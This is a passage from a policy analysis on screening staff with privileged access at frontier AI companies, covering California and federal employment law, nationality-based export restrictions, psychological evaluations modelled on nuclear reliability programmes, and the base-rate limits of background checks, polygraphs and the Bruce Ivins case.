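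Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but the first open question in their draft is whether private vetting can suffice for SL5 at all, or whether companies need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Even a clearance would not settle the matter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* cautions that world-class personnel security still leaves some risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. It recommends that developers include in their risk reports a summary of their background checks for high-risk roles and any security violations by staff. Outsiders could then judge the vetting without relying only on a company's assurance that it is strict.

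### Confidential checks in California

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies to background reports that an employer commissions from an outside firm. The employer must tell the person in writing what the investigation will cover, get their written permission, and offer them a copy of the report.

Letting applicants read their background reports is a sensible protection for ordinary jobs, since they can correct mistakes that could cause them to lose work. It works badly when the investigators are looking for spies. If a report notes that an applicant's former supervisor has links to a foreign military laboratory, the applicant learns which connection the company found. An applicant working for an intelligence service could pass that on, which would help the next recruit prepare a better cover story.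 Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

The law's disclosure rule does not apply when an employer commissions a report because it suspects wrongdoing, so the problem is mainly with routine screening. Just Security proposes that Congress override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI roles and leave the other protections alone. That would help companies, but an applicant who lost a job over a mistaken report might never find out why. A reviewer outside the security team with access to the whole report could catch some of those mistakes.

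### Help from the government

According to *AI Security Priorities*, the government could help by extending the clearance system to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or by running tailored investigations that borrow parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Clearances would suit companies that already do classified work, but with rare exceptions only US citizens can hold them, so they would exclude many of the people who build the models. Tailored investigations could cover everyone, but they need legal authority and clear rules about which companies and jobs they apply to.

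Experts surveyed for the paper ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the top ten for importance. The paper also warns that heavy personnel security can slow research, put off talented applicants and leave a company dependent on a few cleared people.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows federal agencies to help AI companies vet staff but doesn't require it. The memorandum, which President Trump issued in June, gave the defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI, and it lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things these partnerships "may include". Just Security hopes that, if agencies do help, the government will keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access, which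 would also ease the problem with California's law.

Under that arrangement, a company would have to act on a verdict it cannot examine. An official who confuses two people with the same name could end a career, and neither the employer nor the employee could point out the error. People who lose a government clearance usually get a statement of reasons and a chance to appeal, and AI researchers should have something equivalent.

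### Nationality

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. US export rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says that treating access to a model the same way is novel. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

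The letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic believed the trigger was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, which had nothing to do with its staff. On 26 June, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). For two weeks, foreign researchers had been unable to use their own employer's best model, regardless of their records. Just Security warns that the government could do the same with future models from any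 company, and cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models.

There is a security case for restrictions because governments often have more power over their own citizens than over other people, particularly citizens with family at home. China now requires relatives of some leading AI and chip executives to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). That rule concerns people at Chinese companies, but a state with such powers could also use them to pressure a researcher in San Francisco.

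Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official paid for the OpenAI engineer's family to fly out of the country after the arrest. They also allege that the engineer uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. A private employer cannot see most foreign intelligence contacts, so a supporter of restrictions could argue that nationality is the best substitute it has for that information.

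Banning foreign nationals would be an inaccurate substitute for background checks and could exclude many skilled researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In a second study, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures overstate how many people a ban would cover, because US export rules do not count citizens, permanent residents or recognised refugees as foreign persons, wherever they were born. The companies do not publish their own numbers. A ban would also miss people like David Smith, who spied for Russia while guarding his own country's embassy, and the US citizens whom INSA describes as paid helpers in hiring frauds.

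Discrimination law limits how companies may screen staff on their own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from treating people worse because of their national origin. It makes an exception for jobs covered by a federal security programme, but a company's voluntary screening scheme does not qualify. Immigration law also bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company that rejected Chinese-born applicants for custodian jobs out of sincere concern about espionage would therefore still be taking a serious legal risk.

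Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. Under the arms export rules, nationality alone already does not bar a person from access to defence material, and firms in other industries have managed foreign staff for decades with written plans that combine screening, access limits and training. A nationality rule would exclude a Chinese citizen who has not been home for ten years but admit an American who consults for a Chinese state laboratory. A contacts test would pick out the American.

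Nationality would still matter. Licence exceptions cover people from some partner countries but not from China, so a Chinese researcher may need an individual licence to work with controlled technology and cannot do that work until it arrives. US policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals technical data on weapons. Just Security expects that companies would have to keep Chinese employees out of some weapons-related safety tests, but not away from the models altogether.

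A contacts test can also unintentionally become a nationality test. Read literally, "continuing contact with nationals" of China includes an employee's weekly call to their mother in Shanghai. If the criteria instead covered whom the contact works for, what the contact has asked for, and whether the employee reported the contact, they would exclude the mother but still catch a royal who keeps offering the employee a job.

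## How a psychological evaluation is done

Some employers add a psychological evaluation to the background check for dangerous jobs. The best documented procedure is the Human Reliability Program, which the US Department of Energy runs for people who work with nuclear weapons and the materials in them. An AI company could copy some of it to evaluate its custodians, but employment law prevents private employers from using much of the rest.

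### The Human Reliability Program

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* covers people who handle, guard or transport nuclear explosives or large quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It also covers people who know the weak points in the protection of those shipments. Managers can nominate other jobs whose holders could seriously harm national security. Before doing so, they must determine whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. An AI company follows the same order when it moves researchers to a restricted interface before deciding whom to vet.

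A candidate must hold a Q clearance, which allows access to top-secret nuclear information, and sign forms that let the programme collect and share personal records. Before the programme's physician and psychologist may assess the candidate, the employer must give them a job task analysis, which describes what the job involves and the skills it takes. An AI company should copy this rule, because a clinician who knows only that somebody "works on AI" cannot judge how much harm a lapse of attention or temper would do.

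The psychologist must have a doctorate in clinical psychology, a state licence and at least three years of postdoctoral clinical experience, mainly in assessment and testing. The candidate takes a written test and then a semi-structured interview, in which the psychologist can adapt the questions to the answers. If a candidate mentions a recent divorce, for example, the psychologist might ask about sleep, drinking and money.

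Certification lasts at most 12 months, and most of the steps then start again.

| Step | After the first certification |
|---|---|
| Written psychological test | Every third year, or sooner if there is reason |
| Interview with the psychologist | Every year |
| Medical examination | Every year |
| Supervisor's review | Every year, with immediate removal if a serious concern comes up |
| Drug and alcohol tests | At random at least once every 12 months, and after an incident or on reasonable suspicion |
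| Review of the clearance file | Every year |

The supervisor's review relies on personal knowledge of the employee. Supervisors must report signs such as deceit, repeated financial irresponsibility, uncontrolled anger, unusual stress or a marked change in mood. If a supervisor reasonably believes that an employee has become unreliable, the employee must stop the work at once. Certified staff must report such signs in their colleagues and themselves, and must immediately disclose any condition that needs medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the programme's medical staff before going back to normal duties. Rules like these may lead some people to avoid treatment.

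Staff have two hours to report for a random test. Anyone with a confirmed breath alcohol reading of 0.02 or higher goes home and cannot do the sensitive work for 24 hours. The programme also excludes people who have taken a hallucinogen in the past five years, which would probably rule out some good candidates at a San Francisco AI company.

The psychologist sends the results only to the programme's physician or the site's medical director, who combines them with the medical findings and makes a recommendation. A management official considers that recommendation alongside the supervisor's report and the drug tests, and a security specialist reviews the clearance file. A certifying official, who is the site's senior federal manager or someone that manager appoints, makes the final decision, and any doubt counts against the candidate.

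If a concern arises later, the management official can temporarily remove the employee from the work. The employee gets written notice within five business days, and the removal alone is not a reason to cut pay. The site's manager can then reinstate the employee, order steps such as treatment, or revoke the certification and explain why in writing. An employee who loses certification has 20 working days to ask the same manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge from another office. At the hearing, the employee can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's witnesses.

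The rules of that hearing favour the department. The employee has to show that the decision was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify reversing it. The judge ignores any evidence of recovery since the decision and resolves doubts in favour of security. Either side can then ask an under secretary of the department to review the ruling. A private company should keep the written reasons and the outside judge, but it would have trouble defending a rule that puts the burden of proof on the employee, because US disability law often requires the employer to justify an exclusion.

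### Power plants, laboratories and airlines

Nuclear power plants use a lighter procedure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* applies to people who enter protected areas without an escort and to people who could affect a plant's safety or security electronically, even from off site. They all take a standardised test, for which a psychologist or psychiatrist has set thresholds in advance. A clinician interviews only those whose scores cross a threshold and those in critical jobs.

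People in critical jobs include network administrators, IT staff who secure the plant's networks, and managers who approve other people's access. Their roles are the closest match in any of the schemes to privileged roles at an AI company. They repeat the assessment at least every five years. Anyone the plant turns down can learn why, submit more information and get an independent internal review, but has no access in the meantime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes fewer random drug tests for most plant employees, though not for those with critical safety or security duties.

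The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began its own scheme in 2006 for its highest-containment laboratories, where staff handle the most dangerous pathogens. NIH's *Biological Surety Program* describes an evaluation of mental stability, stress tolerance, decision-making and reliability. Scientists, maintenance crews and administrators with access to restricted areas all go through it. NIH uses the findings only to decide who is suitable for the work and to offer clinical support. Medical and behavioural screening for such laboratories generally takes one to two months or longer, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. *Personnel Reliability*, from the US health department agency ASPR, lists psychological testing among the measures laboratory programmes may include, and cautions that no such programme can eliminate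 insider risk.

European airlines started later, after Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz locked the captain out of the cockpit on 24 March 2015 and flew the aircraft into a French mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. A task force at EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that all airline pilots undergo a psychological evaluation during training or before entering service. New rules then required airlines, for the first time, to assess pilots before hiring them (Reuters, *Europe adopts new pilot mental health rules after Germanwings crash*, 2018). The requirement took effect on 14 February 2021, according to *EASA Compliance* from ZHAW, a Swiss university.

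Two features of the airline rules would suit an AI company. The European Commission required airlines to give all pilots access to a support programme for psychological problems, so pilots can seek help from someone other than the examiner. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority expects a record of the procedures, the people involved, the criteria and instruments, and how long the result stays valid. With such a record, a company can show a rejected candidate that everybody faced the same assessment.

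### What the tests measure

The best-known written tests are versions of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), first published in the 1940s. The latest, the MMPI-3, has 335 statements that the person marks true or false. Each of its scales counts the answers to a particular group of statements. To build most of the original scales, the test's developers gave the statements to psychiatric patients with a certain diagnosis and to a comparison group, mostly hospital visitors, and kept the statements that the two groups answered differently. The scales in later editions were rebuilt with newer statistical methods, but most still measure problems such as low mood, anxiety, suspicion of others and impulsive behaviour.

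Software converts the count for each scale into a T-score, on which the general population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Psychologists usually look more closely at scores of 65 or above. About 8% of the general population score that high on any one scale, and many of them are healthy, so a single high score is only a reason to ask more questions.

Other scales check how the person took the test. Some detect random answers or exaggerated symptoms, and others detect people who deny faults that nearly everyone has, such as losing their temper. Job applicants often score high on that last kind because they want the job.

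A high score can have an innocent explanation, which the psychologist can look for in the interview. For example, a custodian may agree with several statements about being watched or followed. That would be worrying in most jobs, but the company has probably warned its custodians that foreign intelligence services are interested in them. A psychologist who has read the job task analysis will know that the custodian may be right.

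Tests built this way look for signs of mental disorder rather than disloyalty. The developers compared patients with visitors, and neither group consisted of spies or thieves. An engineer in good mental health who sells model weights could therefore have an ordinary profile. A loyal colleague with depression might have an abnormal one, even though most people with depression never betray anyone.

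The nuclear programme treats reliability and loyalty separately. It defines reliability as the ability to follow safety and security rules, and uses the psychological evaluation to find conditions that could impair that ability. Loyalty is mainly a matter for the clearance investigation and, in some jobs, a counterintelligence evaluation that may include a polygraph test. A private company can seldom get clearances for its custodians, so the part it can most easily copy, the psychological evaluation, has little to do with espionage. The evaluation might still help identify people whose judgement has suffered through illness, drinking or a personal crisis, though its accuracy is a separate question.

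Integrity tests come closer to measuring loyalty. Their questions cover attitudes to theft and rule-breaking, and sometimes past dishonesty. Their weakness is that applicants can usually guess which answers the employer wants.

### What US law allows

The Americans with Disabilities Act limits when an employer with 15 or more staff can ask about health. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces the act's employment rules. Its *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) counts a psychological test as a medical examination if it provides evidence that could identify a mental disorder. A test that an employer designs and uses only to measure honesty or habits is not a medical examination, so applicants can take such a test before a job offer.

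In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI was a medical examination, even though the employer had tried to treat it as an ordinary personality test. Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances, made employees who wanted promotion take tests that included 502 MMPI questions. It argued that it was interested only in personality traits and that no psychologist had interpreted the answers. The court reasoned that the test was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and that a high score on a scale such as paranoia could keep someone with a disorder from being promoted.

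The act treats three stages of employment differently, as EEOC's *Questions and Answers* explains. California's own employment law is stricter after a job offer.

| Stage | Federal rule on medical examinations | California rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before a job offer | None, even if related to the job | The same |
| After a conditional offer, before work starts | Allowed if everyone entering the same job category takes it | Allowed on the same condition, but it must also be job-related and consistent with business necessity |
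| During employment | Only if job-related and consistent with business necessity | The same |

The offer must be real, meaning the employer has already evaluated all the non-medical information it could reasonably get. If the employer then rejects someone because of a disability the test revealed, it must show that the reason was job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the reason was safety, it must show a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable accommodation would reduce enough. The 1995 guidance predates a 2008 amendment that widened the act's definition of disability, so the act now protects more people.

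The rules for existing employees are the main obstacle to copying the Human Reliability Program. To require a medical examination during employment, a company generally needs objective evidence that a medical condition will stop the employee from doing the essential parts of the job or make them a direct threat. The EEOC rules out periodic medical examinations except in jobs that affect public safety, such as policing, firefighting and flying, or where another federal law requires them. The Department of Energy can insist on yearly interviews because federal regulations require them, but no federal law requires AI companies to hold them.

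A company could argue that its custodians protect public safety, since a stolen model might help somebody carry out an attack. The argument has some merit, but the harm is much less direct than the harm from a pilot becoming ill in the cockpit, and a company that relied on this argument might have to defend it in court.

Drug tests are easier to justify under the federal act because it does not count tests for illegal drugs as medical examinations. Alcohol tests do count as medical examinations, so the EEOC generally rules out periodic ones. California's constitution adds a right to privacy that also binds private employers. In 1990 a state appeals court upheld a verdict for a computer programmer whom a railway had fired for refusing an unannounced urine test. The court reasoned that the programmer's job did not affect safety.

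The right to privacy also covers the questions in a psychological test. In 1991 another California appeals court ruled against the retailer Target, which had given applicants for security guard jobs a test with questions about religion and sexual orientation. Target settled before the state's supreme court ruled, so the decision is not binding, but a company would be wise to leave such questions out. It should also avoid testing for ideology, even though ideology can motivate insiders, because California bars employers from controlling their staff's political activities.

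A separate federal law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, bars most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take a polygraph test. An employer investigating a specific loss, including industrial espionage or sabotage, may request a test if it reasonably suspects an employee who had access, but it cannot discipline anyone on the result alone. The federal government may test certain contractors' staff in defence and intelligence work, which might include some AI company employees on classified projects. California also forbids private employers to demand a polygraph test as a condition of employment.

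### Limits in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats health information as a special category that employers may process only on specific grounds. Consent is a weak ground, because people who need the job may not feel free to refuse. A safer ground is occupational medicine, which includes assessing a person's capacity to work, but it applies only if the professional who handles the data has a duty of secrecy. This is a reason to have a clinician keep the file and give the employer only a conclusion.

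The law also limits these evaluations. Britain's Equality Act bars most health questions before a job offer. In Germany, elected works councils have a say over staff questionnaires and general criteria for assessing employees. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, so a company there could not replace the psychologist with software that analyzes faces on a video call. Airlines can assess pilots more confidently because EU law requires it, whereas an AI company would have to justify the assessments itself.

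### A lawful version for custodians

No frontier AI company has publicly said that it evaluates its staff in this way. These companies reveal little about personnel security, so one might be doing it without outsiders knowing. Any US company that follows RAND's advice to run a personnel reliability programme for its custodians needs a version that complies with the law.

The company would first make custodian a separate job category and write a job task analysis for it. It would finish ordinary vetting and then make a conditional written offer. In California the conviction check also has to wait for the offer, so the company should complete it then, before the candidate sees a clinician. Everyone entering the role then takes the same evaluation, including people the security team has known for years.

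Candidates from inside the company generally count as applicants for the new job, so the same sequence works for them. People who are already custodians when the scheme begins are the hardest to evaluate, because they are existing employees and the company would need a business reason for examining them that would convince a court. It could announce the role again on new terms and invite them to apply, but a court might see that as a way round the law. It may be better to evaluate only people new to the role, and accept that it will take a few years before all custodians have been evaluated.

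An outside clinical psychologist who does not treat any of the company's staff should do the evaluation, for the same fee whatever the result. Before the test, candidates should get a written notice explaining what the evaluation is for and who will receive what information from it. Many clinicians ask about relatives' illnesses by habit, but the psychologist cannot do so here because federal law on genetic information bars employers from collecting family medical history. Testing, interviewing and writing up the result would take most of a day for each person.

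The company then receives a finding of fit, fit with conditions, or not fit. Any conditions, such as no overnight duty for three months, must be ones a manager can apply without knowing the diagnosis. Federal law would allow the company to share more detail with people who need it for the hiring decision. Under California's stricter medical privacy law, a clinician who examines someone at an employer's request and expense may describe limits on the person's fitness for work but not the medical cause.

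A short answer protects the candidate's privacy, but the company must be able to defend a rejection that it cannot explain. Its contract should therefore require the psychologist to keep the full record and the written criteria, and to produce them if the candidate brings a legal claim. Candidates found "not fit" should hear the reasons from the psychologist and be able to get a second opinion from another psychologist. Internal candidates should keep their current job and pay in the meantime.

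The company would have to drop the yearly repeat. For the 12 custodians in the earlier example, the nuclear programme's schedule would mean 12 interviews and about four written tests a year. The company can instead offer voluntary, confidential appointments, and the EEOC still permits managers to ask staff how they are and whether they can do the work. The company could require a new examination only if it had objective evidence that a custodian's condition had become a problem, such as repeated mistakes after a known illness.

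Because there are so few custodians, colleagues may guess the result of a confidential evaluation if, for example, somebody receives an offer in March and is back in their old team in April. The company can reduce this risk by announcing new custodians only once they have started, and by never giving a reason when an offer lapses.

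## What screening can and cannot detect

Background checks, psychological evaluations and polygraph tests mostly flag harmless people, even when examiners are careful, because very few people betray their employer.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an AI company has 500 people in privileged roles and one of them will betray it. The base rate, the share of people tested who will betray the company, is then 0.2%. The company's screening test flags 80% of people who will betray it and 10% of everyone else.

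The test flags about 50 of the 499 harmless employees, and these are false positives. It also has an 80% chance of flagging the insider, so it flags 50.7 people on average. The chance that any one flagged employee is the insider is therefore 0.8 divided by 50.7, or 1.6%.

A flag is still evidence. The insider is eight times as likely to fail as anyone else, so failing raises the probability that a person is the insider from 0.2% to about 1.6%. Passing lowers it to about 0.04%. But no fair employer would dismiss someone over a 1.6% chance.

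The company could give a second test of the same quality to everyone who failed the first. If the two tests are independent, the second flags 10% of the 50 harmless people, or five. The chance that a person who failed both tests is the insider rises to 11%. A third test would raise it to about half, but each extra test also gives the insider another chance to pass.

| Tests failed | Harmless people still flagged | Chance that the insider is still among them | Chance that a flagged person is the insider |
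|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 80% | 1.6% |
| Two | 5 | 64% | 11% |
| Three | 0.5 on average | 51% | 51% |

Real tests are rarely independent. A harmless person who fails one is more likely than others to fail the next, because both tests react to the same things. Someone going through a divorce may seem unsettled on a questionnaire and again in an interview, and a psychologist who knows about the first result may look for confirmation. If half of the harmless people who failed the first test also fail the second, along with 90% of the insiders who failed the first, about 25 harmless people remain. The chance that a flagged person is the insider is then under 3%, so the second test adds very little.

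Giving the same test to only 12 custodians would flag about one harmless person instead of 50, few enough for a company to investigate carefully. A flag would be no more reliable, though, unless custodians were riskier than other staff. If they were ten times as likely to turn, as in the earlier example, the base rate would be 1 in 50 and a flag would be right about 14% of the time.

These calculations all assume that signs of betrayal already exist when the person takes the test. In the British study of past insider cases, only 6% of the insiders had taken the job intending to do harm. A hiring test that could recognise only those people, and caught 80% of them, would have stopped about 5% of all the insiders in that study.

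### The polygraph study

The best-known example of this arithmetic is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study written for the US Department of Energy, which had begun giving polygraph tests to some staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying changes these responses. The same arithmetic applies to the tests that private employers may lawfully use.

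The study's hypothetical example has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The examiner can set a low threshold for failing, to catch most of the spies, or a high one, to fail fewer loyal employees.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| High threshold | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

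At the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. A company that tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would be right about 99.9% of them. Anyone selling a screening test should therefore have to say how many insiders it misses and how many harmless people it flags, because a single accuracy figure shows neither.

These numbers assume an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which the committee thought was higher than the research gave reason to expect. It based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and mostly about mock crimes. Examiners in those studies could ask about one event, but a screening examiner has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once complained to their spouse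 about a project may not know the truthful answer. Fear of being disbelieved can also produce the same bodily responses as lying. A spy might learn to control those responses, which would make the test least effective against the people it is most important to catch.

The National Research Council committee concluded that polygraph screening forced an "unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It also looked for research on combining the polygraph with other screening methods but found no serious studies, so nobody could say whether a real pair of tests would perform more like the 11% or the 3% in the example above. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), Congress directed the department to revamp its polygraph programme in light of the study.

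### Testing laboratory staff

After the FBI named Bruce Ivins in 2008 as the sender of the anthrax letters, some people called for everyone who worked with the most dangerous pathogens to get the kind of scrutiny that nuclear weapons staff get. Two expert bodies considered the idea in 2009, and neither recommended adding psychological tests for all these workers.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, published *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* in 2009. Its working group listed the qualities it would want in scientists with access to these dangerous pathogens and toxins, including sound judgement, emotional stability and freedom from vulnerability to coercion. When the group looked for ways to measure these qualities, it found that some were very hard to measure objectively and that it was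 unclear whether people who lacked them were more likely to do harm.

The board found that psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but identifying someone with malicious intent seemed extremely difficult, if not impossible. Vulnerability to coercion was also hard to judge. Heavy debt, an affair or many foreign contacts might give a blackmailer leverage, but none of them shows that a person would give in. The board considered credit checks nearly meaningless for this group, which ranged from graduate students to tenured professors.

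The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a compulsory national personnel reliability programme. It worried that talented young scientists would choose other fields, and that cutting laboratory staff off from the rest of science might even increase insider risk. It left laboratories free to set up their own programmes and asked those that did to monitor the costs and effects.

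The second body, a committee of the National Research Council, concluded in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) that there was no "silver bullet" that could screen out every potential terrorist. It accepted that integrity tests can predict theft and absenteeism. But no research linked their scores to spying or sabotage, and a person who would steal laboratory equipment might still refuse to hand over a pathogen. Clinical tests were also limited because studies of imprisoned terrorists had found mental illness no more common among them than in the general population.

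The traits that distinguish insiders may also change over time. The committee cited an analysis of about 170 Americans who had spied between 1947 and 2007. Money was the only motive for 74% of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for just 7%, or one person, of those who began in 1990 or later. Screening based on the spies of the 1980s would have looked mainly for greed, while later spies more often had loyalties to another country. AI companies have so few cases of their own that they would have to base a test on insiders from other fields and decades.

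Even simple record checks produce mistakes. The government had checked 31,349 applicants for access to dangerous pathogens against its databases and rejected 192. Fifty-eight appealed, and 22 won. An appeal could succeed only by correcting an error of fact, so more than one in nine rejections appear to have rested on a mistake. The committee recommended a broader appeal process that would also consider the circumstances. It also noted that the low rejection rate did not show whether the checks were too lax or laboratories had already weeded out unsuitable people.

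### Later evidence on psychological tests

Ten years later the US Defense Department asked its personnel security research centre whether to give psychological tests to all or most applicants. For *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine specialists. They found good evidence that some traits, notably narcissism and a tendency to anger and resentment, are related to insider attacks. But much of that evidence comes from case studies of known insiders and from assessments made after the fact, which cannot show how many narcissists never harm anyone.

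The link between these traits and insider attacks is probably weak, and applicants have every reason to hide them. Baweja and colleagues cite research that found that between 24% and 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look better. The tests' built-in checks catch some of this, but someone sent by a foreign intelligence service would be especially motivated to answer well and could get coaching. One alternative relies on a clinician's ratings instead of the applicant's answers, but it takes three to three and a half hours per person, including the interview.

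Baweja and colleagues concluded that testing applicants on a large scale would be premature. But all nine specialists wanted the department to test more people than it did, and the researchers advised starting with the highest-risk jobs. This supports evaluating a few custodians, but not all employees.

The Swedish Armed Forces study mentioned earlier also found that psychological assessments only marginally predicted the measures that security staff later took against insider risk. The sample contained only people with warning signs, so the study could not measure how well an assessment separates them from colleagues who never cause concern. The same limit would apply to an AI company that studied only its own problem cases.

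### The case of Bruce Ivins

Neither 2009 report drew on Ivins's psychiatric records. NSABB noted that nobody had briefed it on the psychiatric side of the investigation. That same year, a federal judge authorised a panel of nine experts, mostly psychiatrists, to study the records, and the panel published its findings in March 2011. *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) reports that the judge wanted to understand Ivins and to know how the country could better defend itself.

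The panel's records went back to 1978, two years before the Army laboratory hired Ivins. According to CBS News' *Panel: Anthrax vetting should have been tougher*, they showed that he already had a long history of diagnosable mental illness, which would have ruled out a "secret" clearance and therefore any access to anthrax. About a year before he was hired, he had revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist. He left this history off his medical forms but named the psychiatrist on other disclosure forms. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although Ivins had signed waivers that would have let them do so (ABC News, 2011).

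There were other clues. At a panel talk written up by NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, Ronald Schouten said that Ivins had put question marks beside items about depression and multiple personality on his clearance forms. Nobody asked him why. Letters from his therapists went unread because they were long and hard to decipher.

Gregory Saathoff, the psychiatrist who chaired the panel, is confident that reading the records would have kept Ivins out of the laboratory. In a published talk, *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001* (Saathoff, 2023), he describes a man who stalked and harassed a former colleague for decades, broke into sorority houses and fantasized about killing people. A therapist stopped treating him in 2000 because she feared he might kill someone. Saathoff's claim is persuasive for 1980, because the Army already had rules that would have excluded Ivins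 and permission to see the evidence.

A psychological test might not have done as well. Ivins's colleagues considered him eccentric and liked him, and in 2003 he received the Defense Department's highest award for civilians. Schouten told The Washington Times (2011) that the panel was struck by his capacity to "wall off" parts of his life. Someone who could do that for decades could probably have hidden those parts from a psychologist during a test.

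Doctors who treated Ivins were no safeguard either. According to the panel's findings, reproduced on a blog about the case (Lake 2012), one psychiatrist continued to support his full access to anthrax even after recommending that he be committed to hospital against his will. When the laboratory barred Ivins from its high-containment rooms in 2008, he needed a doctor's letter to return. Saathoff recounts that Ivins went to his own doctor and more or less dictated it. The panel recommended that only clinicians with no connection to the employee should judge fitness for duty, which is a good reason for an AI company to use an outside psychologist.

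It is much harder to say whether a general screening programme would have found Ivins without excluding many harmless people. The panel members knew the FBI's conclusion before they opened his file, and because they studied only him, they could not count the scientists with similar histories who never harmed anyone. If 1% of the 31,349 people who applied for access to dangerous pathogens had a psychiatric history that looked as serious on paper, a rule excluding them would have turned away 313 people. A fairer test would give reviewers Ivins's file from 1980 mixed with other scientists' files, without telling them which was his.

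Many people have had a serious mental illness, but very few have stalked someone for decades or described plans to kill, as Ivins did. A rule about threats and criminal conduct would flag far fewer harmless people than a rule about illness. It would still depend on somebody discovering the conduct, and some of Ivins's came to light only after investigators began to suspect him. An AI company also could not simply demand decades of psychiatric records, because disability and privacy laws limit what it may ask for.

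There is also some doubt that Ivins, who never stood trial, sent the letters. KUNC's *FBI faulted for overstating science in anthrax case* (2011) reports that a scientific review could not establish the anthrax's origin from the laboratory evidence alone. The reviewers also disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the skill to prepare the spores, though they did not judge whether he was guilty. Saathoff, who advised the FBI during the investigation, points out that the judge never asked the panel to decide whether Ivins was guilty. If somebody else sent the letters, better vetting of Ivins would have removed a very ill man from a dangerous job but would not have prevented the attack.

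### The case for screening anyway

The most obvious reason to screen despite the false positives is the harm a missed insider could do. Culp (2013), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that both 2009 reports rejected intrusive checks without considering the risk of mass casualties. If one missed insider could contribute to a catastrophe, 50 unnecessary interviews are a small burden by comparison.

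That argument works only if the interviews can pick out the insider. Doctors can screen many people with a cheap test because they have a more accurate one for those who test positive. The 2003 committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up, and neither does a psychological test for disloyalty. If a company flags 51 people and cannot tell them apart, it must either leave them all in place, so the test changes little, or remove at least 50 harmless people.

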